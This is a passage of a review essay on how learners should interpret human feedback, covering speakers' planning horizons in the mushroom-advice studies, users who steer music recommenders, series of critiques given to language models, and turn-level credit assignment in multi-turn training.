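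Real children and dogs are good at pursuing rewards, yet people manage to teach them. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) infer from this that these learners probably treat feedback as communication at least some of the time. This would help, they explain, because a girl who shares her toys only to earn her father's praise has no reason to share when he is away. If she takes the praise as a sign that sharing is worthwhile, she will still think so when he says nothing. She may also work out what the praise was for, such as keeping her friends. Their evidence that people learn this way is indirect and comes mostly from studies of how children imitate adults, not of reward and punishment.

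## How far ahead the person giving feedback is looking

The horizon of a person giving feedback is the number of future steps or situations they have in mind. For example, a guide on a mushroom walk might tell a beginner, "Take the spotted red one." If the guide is coming along to every patch, the beginner only needs to learn which mushroom to take now. If the beginner will carry on alone, the guide may be looking further ahead and also mean that spotted red mushrooms are good in general.

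The person moving the grocery bag had a horizon of two pushes, but interpreting each push independently meant assuming a horizon of one. A tutoring system makes a similar error if it learns from training episodes that end too soon. With a remark, a person can address something further ahead than with a push, because people can talk about situations that haven't come up yet. So a learner can misjudge the horizon of a single remark even when it is the only feedback.

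### Instructions and descriptions

*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) turns the mushroom walk into a model. Every mushroom has one of three colours and one of three textures, which makes nine kinds. Green is worth 2 and blue −2, spots are worth 1 and stripes −1, and a red colour or a solid texture adds nothing. A spotted green mushroom is therefore worth 3. Each patch holds three different kinds, so there are 84 possible patches.

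The guide sees the first patch and makes one remark, either an *instruction* or a *description*. An instruction names one of the nine kinds. A literal listener, which takes remarks at face value, picks that kind whenever it is available and otherwise picks at random. A description gives one feature a value from −2 to 2, so there are 30 possible descriptions, and the guide may give a false one. A literal listener believes the description and learns nothing about the other features.

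The guide wants the beginner to do well, and values a remark u by

U(u) = present value + (H − 1) × expected future value

The present value is the average reward the beginner gets from the current patch after hearing the remark. The expected future value is the average reward from a patch the beginner might visit later. H is the number of patches the guide has in mind, including the current one. The guide chooses among remarks according to the noisily rational model, with U as the value of each remark.

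Suppose the first patch contains a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid blue one (−2) and a striped blue one (−3). With Sumers and colleagues' settings for the listener, some of the guide's options score as follows.

| Remark | Present value (U at H = 1) | Future value per patch | U at H = 4 | U at H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| "Red is worth 2" (false) | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
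| "Spots are worth 2" (exaggerated) | 0.98 | 0.64 | 2.90 | 6.73 |
| "Spots are worth 1" (true) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 2.37 | 5.74 |
| "Blue is worth −2" (true) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 3.86 | 9.61 |
| "Green is worth 2" (true) | −1.33 | 1.28 | 2.50 | 10.16 |

A guide with a horizon of 1 does best by giving the instruction. Saying "red is worth 2" is almost as good, even though it is false, because the only red mushroom in this patch happens to be the best one. With a horizon of 4, the guide does better by warning against blue. With a horizon of 10, the best remark is about green, even though this patch has no green mushrooms and the beginner will have to pick at random for now.

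At every horizon, exaggerating the value of spots works better than stating it accurately, because the beginner chooses somewhat randomly and a stronger claim makes the choice less random. Sumers and colleagues find that short-horizon speakers often exaggerate, while long-horizon speakers prefer true descriptions. That pattern may be partly due to the values the researchers chose. Green and blue matter most in the long run and are already at the two ends of the scale, so a guide who describes them has no room to exaggerate.

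In simulations that started from each of the 84 patches, with horizons from 1 to 10, the speakers used only descriptions when the horizon was longer than 2.

### Inferring the goal and the horizon together

A listener can work backwards from the remark to the guide's goal, but the answer depends on the horizon. If the listener doesn't know the horizon, it can consider every possible one and add up the results:

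P(goal | u) ∝ P(goal) × Σ P(u | goal, H) × P(H)

The sum is over the possible values of the horizon H. The remark is evidence about H, since an instruction suggests a short horizon and a description suggests a longer one.

The false remark "red is worth 2" in the patch above illustrates how much the horizon matters. Suppose the listener considers only two goals, the guide's real one and a rival under which red is worth 2 and nothing else counts. Suppose also that β is 3 and that the guide can make this remark, give the instruction, or say "blue is worth −2".

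| Horizon the listener assumes | Chance of the remark under the real goal | Chance of the remark under the rival goal | Resulting belief in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 9% | 62% | 88% |
| 1 or 4, equally likely | 21% | 47% | 70% |

A guide thinking only of this patch would make the remark equally often under either goal, so it is no evidence about red in general. A guide thinking of four patches would seldom make it unless red mattered. A listener who assumes the guide is thinking only of this patch therefore stays undecided, while one who assumes the guide is thinking of four becomes fairly sure of the wrong goal.

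These figures use U divided by H, as in *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up to the first paper. Without the division, a longer horizon would also increase the differences in U between remarks, which has the same effect as raising β. The listener would then treat far-sighted guides as more reliable, and its belief in the rival at a horizon of 4 would be above 99%.

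In the original simulations, a listener that knew the speaker's horizon gained most over a literal listener when that horizon was short. Sumers and colleagues then fixed the speaker's horizon at 1 and varied the horizon the listener assumed from 1 to 10. When the listener assumed too long a horizon, it generalised too broadly and earned less in future patches than the literal listener, which did no reasoning about the speaker. This is one case of a more general risk in assuming that people intend to teach.

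A listener that treated horizons of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 as equally likely drew more cautious conclusions and avoided that loss.

### What people say when they act as guides

For the follow-up, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online to advise tourists on mushrooms, and kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each advised 28 tourists, giving 2,772 remarks in total. A tourist's itinerary had one visible patch followed by zero, one or three unknown ones, so the horizon was 1, 2 or 4. Participants chose their remarks from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions, and never saw what the tourists did next.

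Much as the model predicts, people favoured instructions when the tourist was visiting one patch and descriptions when there were more to come. The researchers then gave the remarks to five simulated listeners and measured how well each would do in an average future patch, where perfect choices would earn 1.75. They also let each listener go on learning from 25 choices of its own and measured the reward it lost (its regret).

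| Listener | Future reward per patch | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener that inferred the horizon did slightly but significantly better on future reward than the one that was given it. People didn't follow the theory exactly, which could explain this. Someone advising a tourist with one patch to visit may still give general advice, which a listener that assumes a horizon of 1 will misinterpret. After each listener had made 25 choices of its own, though, the one that was given the horizon had lower regret.

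The listener with a fixed horizon of 4 also beat the literal one, although the simulations gave reason to doubt it would. The two tests differ in ways that favour it here. With the human guides, the true horizon was often 2 or 4, and at its furthest from the assumed 4 it was 1. In the simulated test, every speaker had a horizon of 1 and the listener could assume as much as 10. The human guides were also more honest than the simulated ones. They regularly said that spots were worth 1 when claiming 2 would have earned the tourist more.

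This honesty can mislead a listener that expects people to say whatever is useful, true or not. Compared with the literal reading, inferring the horizon and the goal raised future reward by 0.42 on the 1,203 instructions but lowered it by 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions. By these figures, a listener that believed the descriptions and reasoned only about the instructions would have scored about 0.97, better than any of the five. Sumers and colleagues suggest adding a preference for truth to the model of the speaker.

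Each tourist received a single remark, so the experiment doesn't show whether a listener could infer how far ahead a guide is looking in a longer conversation, where the guide might give an instruction now and save the description for later.

### Music listeners who train their recommendations

People can also use actions rather than words to influence what happens later. Somebody might skip a song they enjoy because they worry that a streaming service will otherwise play too many like it. Recommender systems, which choose songs, videos or posts for each user from past behaviour, are usually built on the assumption that a reaction to a song depends only on the song. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*.

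The researchers contrast two kinds of user. A naive user reacts in whatever way is most enjoyable now. A strategic user picks reactions that maximise total enjoyment over T recommendations, given their beliefs about how the algorithm works. When T is 1, the two behave identically. The researchers therefore tried to change people's beliefs about the algorithm and about whether their reactions would matter later.

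They recruited 750 people and analysed 657. Participants used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions, the first of them a warm-up. The player chose songs at random whatever people did, so the songs themselves could not explain differences between groups. The experiment varied two things:

- **Incentive.** Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, based on how they had used the player. The other half believed that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population.
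- **Information.** Before the second session, one group read that the algorithm would rely more on likes and dislikes, and another that it would rely more on listening time. A third group received no such information.

The table gives average differences in the second session. The listening-time figures are on a logarithmic scale, where −0.2 means a fall of about 18%.

| Outcome | Likes matter, compared with no information | Listening time matters, compared with no information | Expecting recommendations, compared with not |
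|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
| Skips within five seconds | not significant | not significant | +3.0 |
| Other clicks on the player | not significant | not significant | +6.9 |
| Average listening time per song | not significant | not significant | −0.2 |
| Variation in listening time | −0.2 (p = .06) | +0.2 (p = .06) | −0.3 |

The effects on likes and dislikes are large. People who thought these buttons mattered used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time mattered. The evidence on listening time is weaker. A strategic listener who believes the algorithm measures time should stay longer on songs they want more of and leave the others sooner, which would increase the variation in their listening times. Both differences in variation between the information groups are in the predicted direction, but neither is significant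 at the 5% level.

Participants may simply have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people who expected recommendations made more of the other clicks on the player, even though the instructions never mentioned those clicks. They also note that people who read about listening time used fewer likes, which the instructions given to that group hadn't mentioned.

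This makes mere obedience a poor explanation, but it doesn't prove that people were planning. Someone who expects personal recommendations may take more interest in the task and click more. If participants were planning, the information about the algorithm should also have mattered most to those who expected recommendations. The researchers found no strong evidence that it did. They suggest that people brought habits from services such as Spotify and assumed that likes were the best way to train any algorithm.

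The participants' own accounts are more direct evidence of planning. After the sessions, the researchers asked whether people ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. The 47% is a rough figure because ChatGPT sorted the answers, and its counts varied a good deal across ten runs.

### What a system learns if it takes steering for taste

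One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to hear more punk. A system that treats the thumbs-up as a sign of current taste infers that the participant likes the song, and may recommend it again. The thumbs-up misdescribes the current song but works as a request for later ones, whereas the guide's false remark about red was useful at the time but misleading later.

Other participants withheld likes from songs they enjoyed because they didn't want their feeds to fill with similar music. A withheld like registers as indifference in the system. Since the same people will withhold likes whenever a similar song comes up, the system would consistently underrate music that people enjoy in small doses.

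It could also draw the wrong conclusion from comparing two algorithms. Cen and colleagues describe a platform that tests a new algorithm and sees more clicks on its recommendations. Users may like the new recommendations less and be clicking more to nudge the algorithm towards something else, so the platform could be wrong to conclude that they prefer them. If so, behaviour under one algorithm is a poor guide to behaviour under another, for much the same reason that praise for a beginner is a poor guide to praise for an expert.

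A system could use the mushroom listener's method to infer the user's horizon together with their taste, but this would be harder. The mushroom listener knew how its own literal version would respond to each remark, and assumed that the guide knew this too. Users of a music service act on their own theories of the algorithm, which differ from person to person and may be wrong.

### Newer evidence of steering, and of habits that resemble it

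For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. To influence what they would see later, 20 ignored or swiped past posts, 19 started new searches, 14 clicked on posts, and 12 stopped using a platform for a while or switched to another. One participant searched for something new whenever her feed became too narrow. The interviews date from 2022 and 2023 and most participants were 25 or younger, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common these tactics are among users in general.

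Some people give feedback to change what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) describes users who deliberately engage with posts they believe an algorithm suppresses, to bring those posts to a wider audience. A system that treats this engagement as a sign of personal taste will adjust these users' own feeds instead of the feeds of the people they want to reach.

Steering also has a cost, because a user has to give up something enjoyable now. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead a user has to look before it is worthwhile. In this model, the user decides whether to watch something, but impulse decides for how long, and the algorithm maximises watching time. Tempting content holds attention longer, but worthwhile content has a higher reward for this user. If other users' behaviour makes tempting content the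 default, the user should refuse it only if

horizon > r(worthwhile) / (r(worthwhile) − r(tempting))

where r is the reward. With rewards of 10 and 5, the user has to look more than 2 steps ahead. With rewards of 10 and 9, the threshold is 10 steps, because refusing costs almost as much as it gains later. A user with a shorter horizon keeps watching the tempting content, and the algorithm keeps recommending it. From the watching alone, a platform can't tell this user from one who really prefers the tempting content.

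Shirali also considers a button that lets users signal disinterest in exchange for a small loss of reward. Suppose the rewards are 10 and 9, tempting content holds attention 1.5 times as long, and pressing the button subtracts 1 from the user's reward. The threshold then falls from 10 steps to 5, because the user can send the signal without giving up all of the tempting content. The result is purely theoretical and assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves.

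A field experiment shows how a recommender can treat temporary behaviour as lasting taste even when users aren't trying to steer it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studies a temporary campaign to promote a social good on a platform. The campaign changed what people engaged with, and the recommender learned from this and altered the mix of content in their feeds. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended.

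People may also change their behaviour for a learning system without looking ahead. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), Treiman, Ho and Kool had 213 people respond to proposed splits of $10. Those who believed they were training an AI they would meet later rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group did, but treated offers of $4 to $6 no differently.

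In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people gave up money while training an AI, apparently looking ahead to fairer offers later. In a second experiment, people did this even when only others would meet the AI. They also kept up the new behaviour in a later session, when they knew they were no longer training anything. A system that took those later choices for their ordinary preferences would be wrong, even though nobody was trying to steer it any more.

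*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tests whether people plan or rely on intuition when they train an AI. The AI would learn to respond to proposals that the participants or other people made in a later session. Accepting low offers would earn participants money immediately and could also teach the AI to accept low offers later. Participants still rejected unfair offers, which the researchers attribute to intuition. A person who cared more about fairness than money might have planned the same choice. But if the researchers are right, a system that interpreted these rejections as part of a long-term plan would make the same mistake as the mushroom listener that assumed too long a horizon.

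## Critiques of language models given in a series

An editor asks a language model for a report and gets a draft that backs every claim with evidence, most of it padding. "Strip this down to the bare claims," the editor writes. The editor reads the bare version, sees that only two claims are open to dispute, and adds, "Now put the evidence back for those two." The editor wanted some evidence in the report all along, but had to see the claims on their own to find out which ones needed it.

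In this constructed example, *support* measures whether the disputed claims have evidence, and *padding* measures whether the text carries unnecessary evidence. An editor with the selective goal gives support a weight of 3, while an editor with the minimal goal gives it 0. Both give padding a weight of −2.

| Version | Support | Padding | Reward under the selective goal | Reward under the minimal goal |
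|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Bare claims | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Final text | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

From the first comment alone, a reward model (a program that scores texts while a language model trains) learns to rank the bare claims above the draft, which is wrong under the selective goal. If it starts with even odds on the two goals and β is 1, the probability it assigns to the selective goal falls to 23%. The second comment favours the selective goal, but if the reward model scores each comment separately, that probability rises only to 37%.

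For the sequence reading, the editor's other options were to leave the draft alone, or to strip it and stop there (with either the first comment or the second):

P(strip, then restore | selective) = e³ / (e¹ + 2e⁰ + e³) = 0.810

P(strip, then restore | minimal) = e⁰ / (e⁻² + 2e⁰ + e⁰) = 0.319

| What the learner uses | Belief in the selective goal after one report | After ten reports |
|---|---|---|
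| The first comment only | 23% | below 0.1% |
| Each comment separately | 37% | 0.4% |
| The final text compared with the draft | 50% | 50% |
| The whole series | 72% | over 99% |

The series of comments helps distinguish the two editors, because an editor with the minimal goal had no reason to write the second comment. Comparing the final text with the draft does not help, because both editors prefer the final text by the same margin.

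Unlike a push, a comment can state the plan. "Strip this for now, and I'll tell you what to restore" would prevent the misunderstanding. A learner may even treat the editor's not asking for the final text straight away as a sign that they don't have the selective goal. If the learner counts that request among the possible first comments, its belief in the selective goal falls to 8%. But the editor couldn't have made the request, because they didn't yet know which claims needed evidence.

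### What the critic wants, and which turn deserves the credit

The calculation above infers what the critic wants. A developer who trains a model on such conversations must also decide how much each step contributed to the final result, a problem called credit assignment. Even someone who knows the editor's exact weights has to decide whether the stripping turn deserves credit for a final text worth 3 or blame for lowering the score from 1 to 0.

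Research on users' comments and on preferences over conversations mostly addresses the first problem. Research on scoring turns and training critics addresses the second, and usually replaces the human critic with tests or known answers, so there are no hidden wishes to infer.

### Users' follow-up comments as training data

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in two collections of real conversations: LMSYS-chat-1M, where people were mostly testing and comparing models, and WildChat, where people used GPT models for free in exchange for sharing their logs. The researchers labelled the user messages in 109 conversations by hand. About two-thirds of users' second messages contained feedback, as did 109 of the 111 messages from the fifth onwards, and most of this feedback was negative.

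Praise was an unreliable signal in the study. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users often praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused.

They therefore concentrated on messages in which users complained about the previous reply. For each complaint, they had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, use it to rewrite the criticised reply, and also write a new reply from scratch without it. A reward model, rather than a person, then compared the two. It chose the rewritten reply 48% of the time when given the complaint, but only 19% of the time when given just the original request.

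They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations per condition and had GPT-4 score the models' answers on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users. The results for WildChat data were as follows.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
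|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, replies from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, replies from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests that drew complaints, replies using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the content of complaints helped with the short questions and hurt with the complex ones. With the LMSYS data, scores on WildBench also fell, but only Vicuna improved on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely. The data were also noisy. When they checked their automatic detector against the hand labels, only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found 36% of all the feedback.

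In the editor's case, the method would use the first comment to teach the model to answer a request for a report with bare claims, which the editor doesn't want. It would use the second to teach the model to keep some evidence when somebody asks for bare claims. That is closer to the editor's goal, but it disobeys the instruction and would have hidden what the editor was trying to see.

The labels also have no category for a step in a plan. "Now put the evidence back" has to count either as a complaint about a reply that did exactly what the editor asked or as no feedback at all. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they gave all feedback equal weight wherever it came in a conversation and always tied it to the latest reply, though users sometimes want to revise an earlier one.

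A newer method skips the labels. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, ask how the model would have answered if it had known the user's next message. Each token (a word or part of a word) in the original reply gets the credit

credit = log [ P(token | conversation, next message) / P(token | conversation) ]

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains. Once the model has seen the complaint, it gives the extra words a lower probability, so training discourages them. The researchers cut 14,000 WildChat conversations into about 50,000 pieces, each containing the recent history, one reply and the next message. Training on these raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 49.3 to 51.9 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. A smaller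 model gained more on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding prompts.

The history lets the model interpret the editor's second comment in light of the first. But the second comment can't change what the model learned from the first, because training uses each message to judge only the reply before it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the credit their method assigns matches the user's hidden reward, up to a normalising term, under idealised assumptions about how users respond. A user who asks for a temporary step backwards doesn't fit the assumption that each message reflects the quality of the latest reply.

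*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) comes closer to a joint reading. It uses a language model to turn a user's later messages into a list of rules for revising the *first* answer, leaving out messages that change the subject. For the editor, a good list would include "state the claims briefly" and "give evidence for the two disputed claims", which together describe the final text. A list with both "remove all evidence" and "include evidence" would be contradictory unless it also recorded that the second rule replaced part of the first.

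### Scoring the turns of a series

Once the final text has a score, a developer can divide the credit in several ways. Under the selective goal, the stripping and restoring turns would receive the following amounts.

| Way of scoring | Stripping turn | Restoring turn |
|---|---|---|
| The score of the version it produced | 0 | 3 |
| The final score for every turn | 3 | 3 |
| The change in score it caused | −1 | 3 |
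| The change in score, with half of any gain passed back to the turn before | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The final score compared with making no change at that turn | 2 | 3 |

**Pooling** uses the first row and treats all the responses as independent samples, so a developer can train on them with ordinary single-answer methods. The stripping turn then looks worthless. Training on single answers can also leave a model bad at using feedback. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained this way gave the same wrong answer five times in a row on 70% of the problems it failed.

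To fix this, they trained on whole series in which an automatic "try again" followed each wrong answer, which raised success over several turns by up to 14%. No person wrote any of the feedback. The reward for a correct answer also shrank with each turn, to encourage quick solutions. As a result, every detour lowers the reward, even one that the model needs.

**Giving every turn the final score** credits the stripping turn, but it would credit a useless turn just as much. *REVES* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a series with two wrong answers followed by a correct one, where training reinforces all three. These errors in credit cancel out over many series, because wrong answers also occur in series that fail, but the signal for any single turn is weak.

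REVES treats a wrong answer as a place to recover from instead of something to imitate. It rests on an exact formula for the chance of eventually succeeding:

P(success) = Σ visits(z) × P(next answer is correct | z)

Here z is a situation, such as a question with a wrong answer and an error message, and visits(z) is how often the model is expected to reach it. The method collects series that end in success, turns each intermediate answer into a separate exercise, and trains the model to revise the answer and to judge whether it is correct. With up to 32 attempts per problem and public test cases as feedback, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 29.5% of one set of programming problems, compared with 25.5% after standard multi-turn training and 23.0% after single-answer training.

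These exercises are a form of pooling that works well because the tests define success and a model can often correct its program in one step. They raise the chance of recovering from each situation, but an answer gets no reward for leading to a situation that is easier to recover from. If someone applied REVES to the editor's report, the model would learn to turn the bare claims into the final text but get no reward for producing the bare claims.

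**Judging turns in hindsight** can give credit to a useful detour. *CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. After each attempt, a second language model saw all the searches and the right answer, and marked each search good or bad. The good searches shared one unit of credit equally, so padding an attempt with extra searches could not raise the total. Training combined this credit with the final score.

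On four sets of questions, the larger of their two models answered an average of 38.4% of questions exactly right, compared with 35.3% when it learned only from the final score. Hiding the right answer from the judge reduced the average to 36.6%. The researchers also compared several scoring methods with human labels on 20 attempts. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human labels about 80% of the time, and the method that gave every search the final score matched them least often.

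The critic is a model, and people checked only a small sample of turns. The judge also looked for searches that found useful information rather than misleading or redundant results. A search that ruled out a wrong idea by returning nothing might still count as bad, and the researchers don't report results for such cases separately.

**Sharing credit with earlier turns** requires a record of which turns depended on which. In *WorkRover*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model for office work, where it might read a table in one turn and use it in a report in a later one. Programs checked the files before and after each turn to score them. A turn that raised the score received at least half of the gain, and the rest was split equally among the earlier turns whose outputs it had directly used. A turn that lowered the score was assigned the whole loss.

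A turn that causes a loss can still come out ahead, because the loss doesn't bar it from a share of later gains. If it lowers the score by d and a later turn that used its output gains g, its credit is

credit = −d + (s × g) / n

where s is the share passed back, at most one half, and n is the number of earlier turns that receive part of it. With a single recipient, the later gain must be more than twice the loss. The editor's stripping turn passes this test, with −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, if one check scores the whole text. But the model has to take the evidence from the original draft, so the turn that wrote the draft also qualifies for a share. The stripping turn then gets −1 + 0.75 = −0.25, and the method counts a necessary step as slightly harmful.

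A turn's credit is only part of its score. Training adds that credit to a measure of how well the whole attempt did compared with others at the same task, so a successful attempt can still reinforce a turn whose own credit is negative. The outcome also depends on the records. If the model retyped the bare claims without opening the stripped file, the stripping turn would get no share and keep its −1.

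One advantage of counting losses in full is that, before any weighting, the credits for all the turns add up to the total change in score. Deleting something and putting it back therefore earns no net credit, unlike the virtual dog's pacing. He and colleagues acknowledge that such cycles can still distort training by moving credit between turns. In their experiments, adding turn credit improved results on all five benchmarks, by up to 5.7 percentage points on those scored in percentages. They don't report how the method treated turns that lowered the score to allow a later gain.

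The most direct way to measure a turn's later effects is to try the alternatives. In *FACT*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this for video editing, where an early cut affects everything after it. Their system restores a project to an earlier state, tries several actions from there, and has the same model finish each version. An action's credit is how much better the final score is than with the model's usual choices. Replaying every action would be too slow, so a second model learns to predict the results.

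For the report, stripping gives a final score of 3 if the evidence comes back and 0 if it doesn't, while leaving the draft alone keeps the score at 1. Stripping is therefore worthwhile only if the evidence has more than a one in three chance of coming back. That chance depends on the editor as well as the model, because the editor writes the second comment only after reading the bare claims. Replaying the model's actions can't reproduce that comment unless a person or program plays the editor.

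FACT's benchmark comes closer to a series of critiques than the other tests because it includes 84 follow-up requests that change an earlier edit. The largest model trained with FACT satisfied both the new request and the earlier requirements in 4 of the 84 cases (4.8%), compared with 2 for the untrained model and 4 for a model trained with another method. These numbers are too small to show that better credit assignment helps with follow-ups. The evidence that FACT identifies useful actions is stronger. It correctly predicted the direction of large effects 92% of the time, compared with 73% for a simpler predictor. A program did most of the scoring, and its scores for 36 videos had a rank correlation of 0.62 with those of three human graders.

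### Critics trained on the next revision

Training can also give credit to the critic. In *RL4F* (2023), a model first learned to imitate existing critiques and was then rewarded according to the quality of another model's revised answers. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming. The critic writes several critiques of the same program, a second model revises the program in response to each, and a critique earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The critic and the writer are both models, so the critic's goal is known in advance.

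On CodeContests, a collection of difficult programming problems, the writer initially solved 7.9%. After one round of comments, it solved 8.4% if the comments came from the same model without special training and 11.8% if they came from the trained critic. After three rounds with the trained critic, it solved 15.2%.

A critic trained on single revisions can be useful over several rounds. But it gets no reward for a critique that makes the next revision fail in order to help a later one. Suppose a critic says, "First write a slow version that is certainly correct, then we'll speed it up." The slow version exceeds the time limit, so the critique earns 0, even if the second revision would have passed.

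The same assumption appears in the simple model that Xie and colleagues use to explain why good critiques matter. A strong critique in this model has a 30% chance of fixing a wrong program and a 90% chance of leaving a right one intact. For a weak critique, the chances are 15% and 70%. If 10% of programs are correct at the start, three rounds of strong critiques raise that share to 61%, while three rounds of weak ones raise it to only 29%. Every wrong program has the same chance of repair, so the model cannot represent a program that fails now but is easier to fix in the next round.

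*Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic in two stages, first to detect errors and then to make suggestions that lead to a correct revision. This separates judging an answer from improving it, but the second stage still scores a suggestion by the revision that follows it.

### Preferences over whole conversations

A person can also judge a conversation after it ends. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) replaces comparisons of single replies with comparisons of entire conversations and develops an algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization, to learn from them. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes several other methods that extend preference training in this way.

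Comparing whole conversations avoids the misleading pair in the editor's example. The learner sees that a conversation ending in the final text beats one that stops at the bare claims, rather than that bare claims beat the draft. With the rewards above, an editor with the selective goal would prefer the first conversation 95% of the time, and one with the minimal goal would prefer it 50% of the time. But a preference between conversations doesn't identify which turn made the difference, so the credit assignment problem remains.

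*CollabLLM* (2025) combines the two problems by estimating how each reply will affect the rest of the conversation. The method samples possible continuations with a simulated user, scores each complete conversation against the user's overall goal, and trains the model to prefer replies that lead to higher scores. Stripping the draft would score well if the simulated editor usually went on to ask for the evidence, and badly if the editor usually stopped there.

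The result therefore depends on a program that behaves like the critic. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) had 11 open models write the user's next message and found that a model's accuracy on a task did not predict the quality of these messages. So a model that edits well may be poor at playing an editor. The researchers also applied CollabLLM's training recipe to a small model to test whether the ability to write such messages can be trained.

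### The missing test on human critiques

None of the studies reviewed compares interpreting human critiques one at a time with interpreting the same critiques together. The grocery bag experiment comes closest, but it used pushes instead of comments. The gains from training on whole series don't substitute for this comparison, because they come mostly from tasks with automatic checks, where a better result may reflect better credit assignment and is weak evidence of what a person wanted.

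Researchers can't test this with conversation logs alone, because the logs don't record the user's goal. They could instead assign editors known priorities and ask them to improve drafts through a series of comments. They could then fit one reward model to the individual comments, another to the final texts, and a third to the whole series, and compare how well each predicts the editors' choices between new texts. To measure how often people request temporary changes as part of a plan, researchers would also need to ask the editors after each comment, before the next reply, whether they expected to keep the change they had just requested.

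## Tutoring moves whose benefit comes later

A student adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5. The tutor could explain common denominators, and the student's next answer would probably be right. Instead, the tutor asks whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2, and waits. The student may stay stuck for a while, but may also notice that the sum is smaller than one of the fractions being added, and remember why adding the numerators and denominators fails.

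In 2007, the education researchers Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called the choice of how much help to give a student the assistance dilemma. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) explain in *The Assistance Dilemma* that a student who gets too little help struggles, while one who gets too much learns nothing because the tutor has done the work.

Withholding an answer is one of several tutoring moves that can look unhelpful when judged on their own. A tutor may question a correct step to find out whether the student knows why it works, which slows down a student who was right. A tutor may let an error continue until it leads to an absurd result, so the student does more wrong work in the meantime. A tutor may also withdraw support by setting a problem without hints, which usually lowers the student's success rate at first.

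Invented figures for the fractions lesson show how much depends on when somebody measures the result.

| Tutor's move | Chance that the next answer is right | Chance of solving a new problem next week |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the method | 95% | 30% |
| Ask the question and wait | 50% | 60% |

Suppose an observer wants to know whether the tutor cares about right answers. The observer compares two goals, one that puts a weight of 4 on the chance of a right answer and one that puts no weight on it. The observer starts with even odds between them and uses a β of 1. The tutor then asks the question. The probability that the tutor cares falls from 50% to 22% if the observer scores the move by the next answer, but rises to 61% if the observer scores it by next week's problem.

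Designers of artificial tutors face the same choice about what to measure, although they set the goal themselves and don't have to infer it. Rewarding a program for how the student does on next week's problem, rather than on the next answer, will teach it to ask questions instead of explaining.

### Inferring a teacher's preferences from chat messages

To see how people teach in their own words, Sumers and colleagues had 104 pairs play a game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen, collecting coloured objects worth between −10 and 10 points. An object's colour determined whether it added or subtracted points, and its shape determined how many. The teacher could see what each object was worth and sent advice by chat after the learner had played. Each pair played ten levels, and the teachers sent 1,040 messages.

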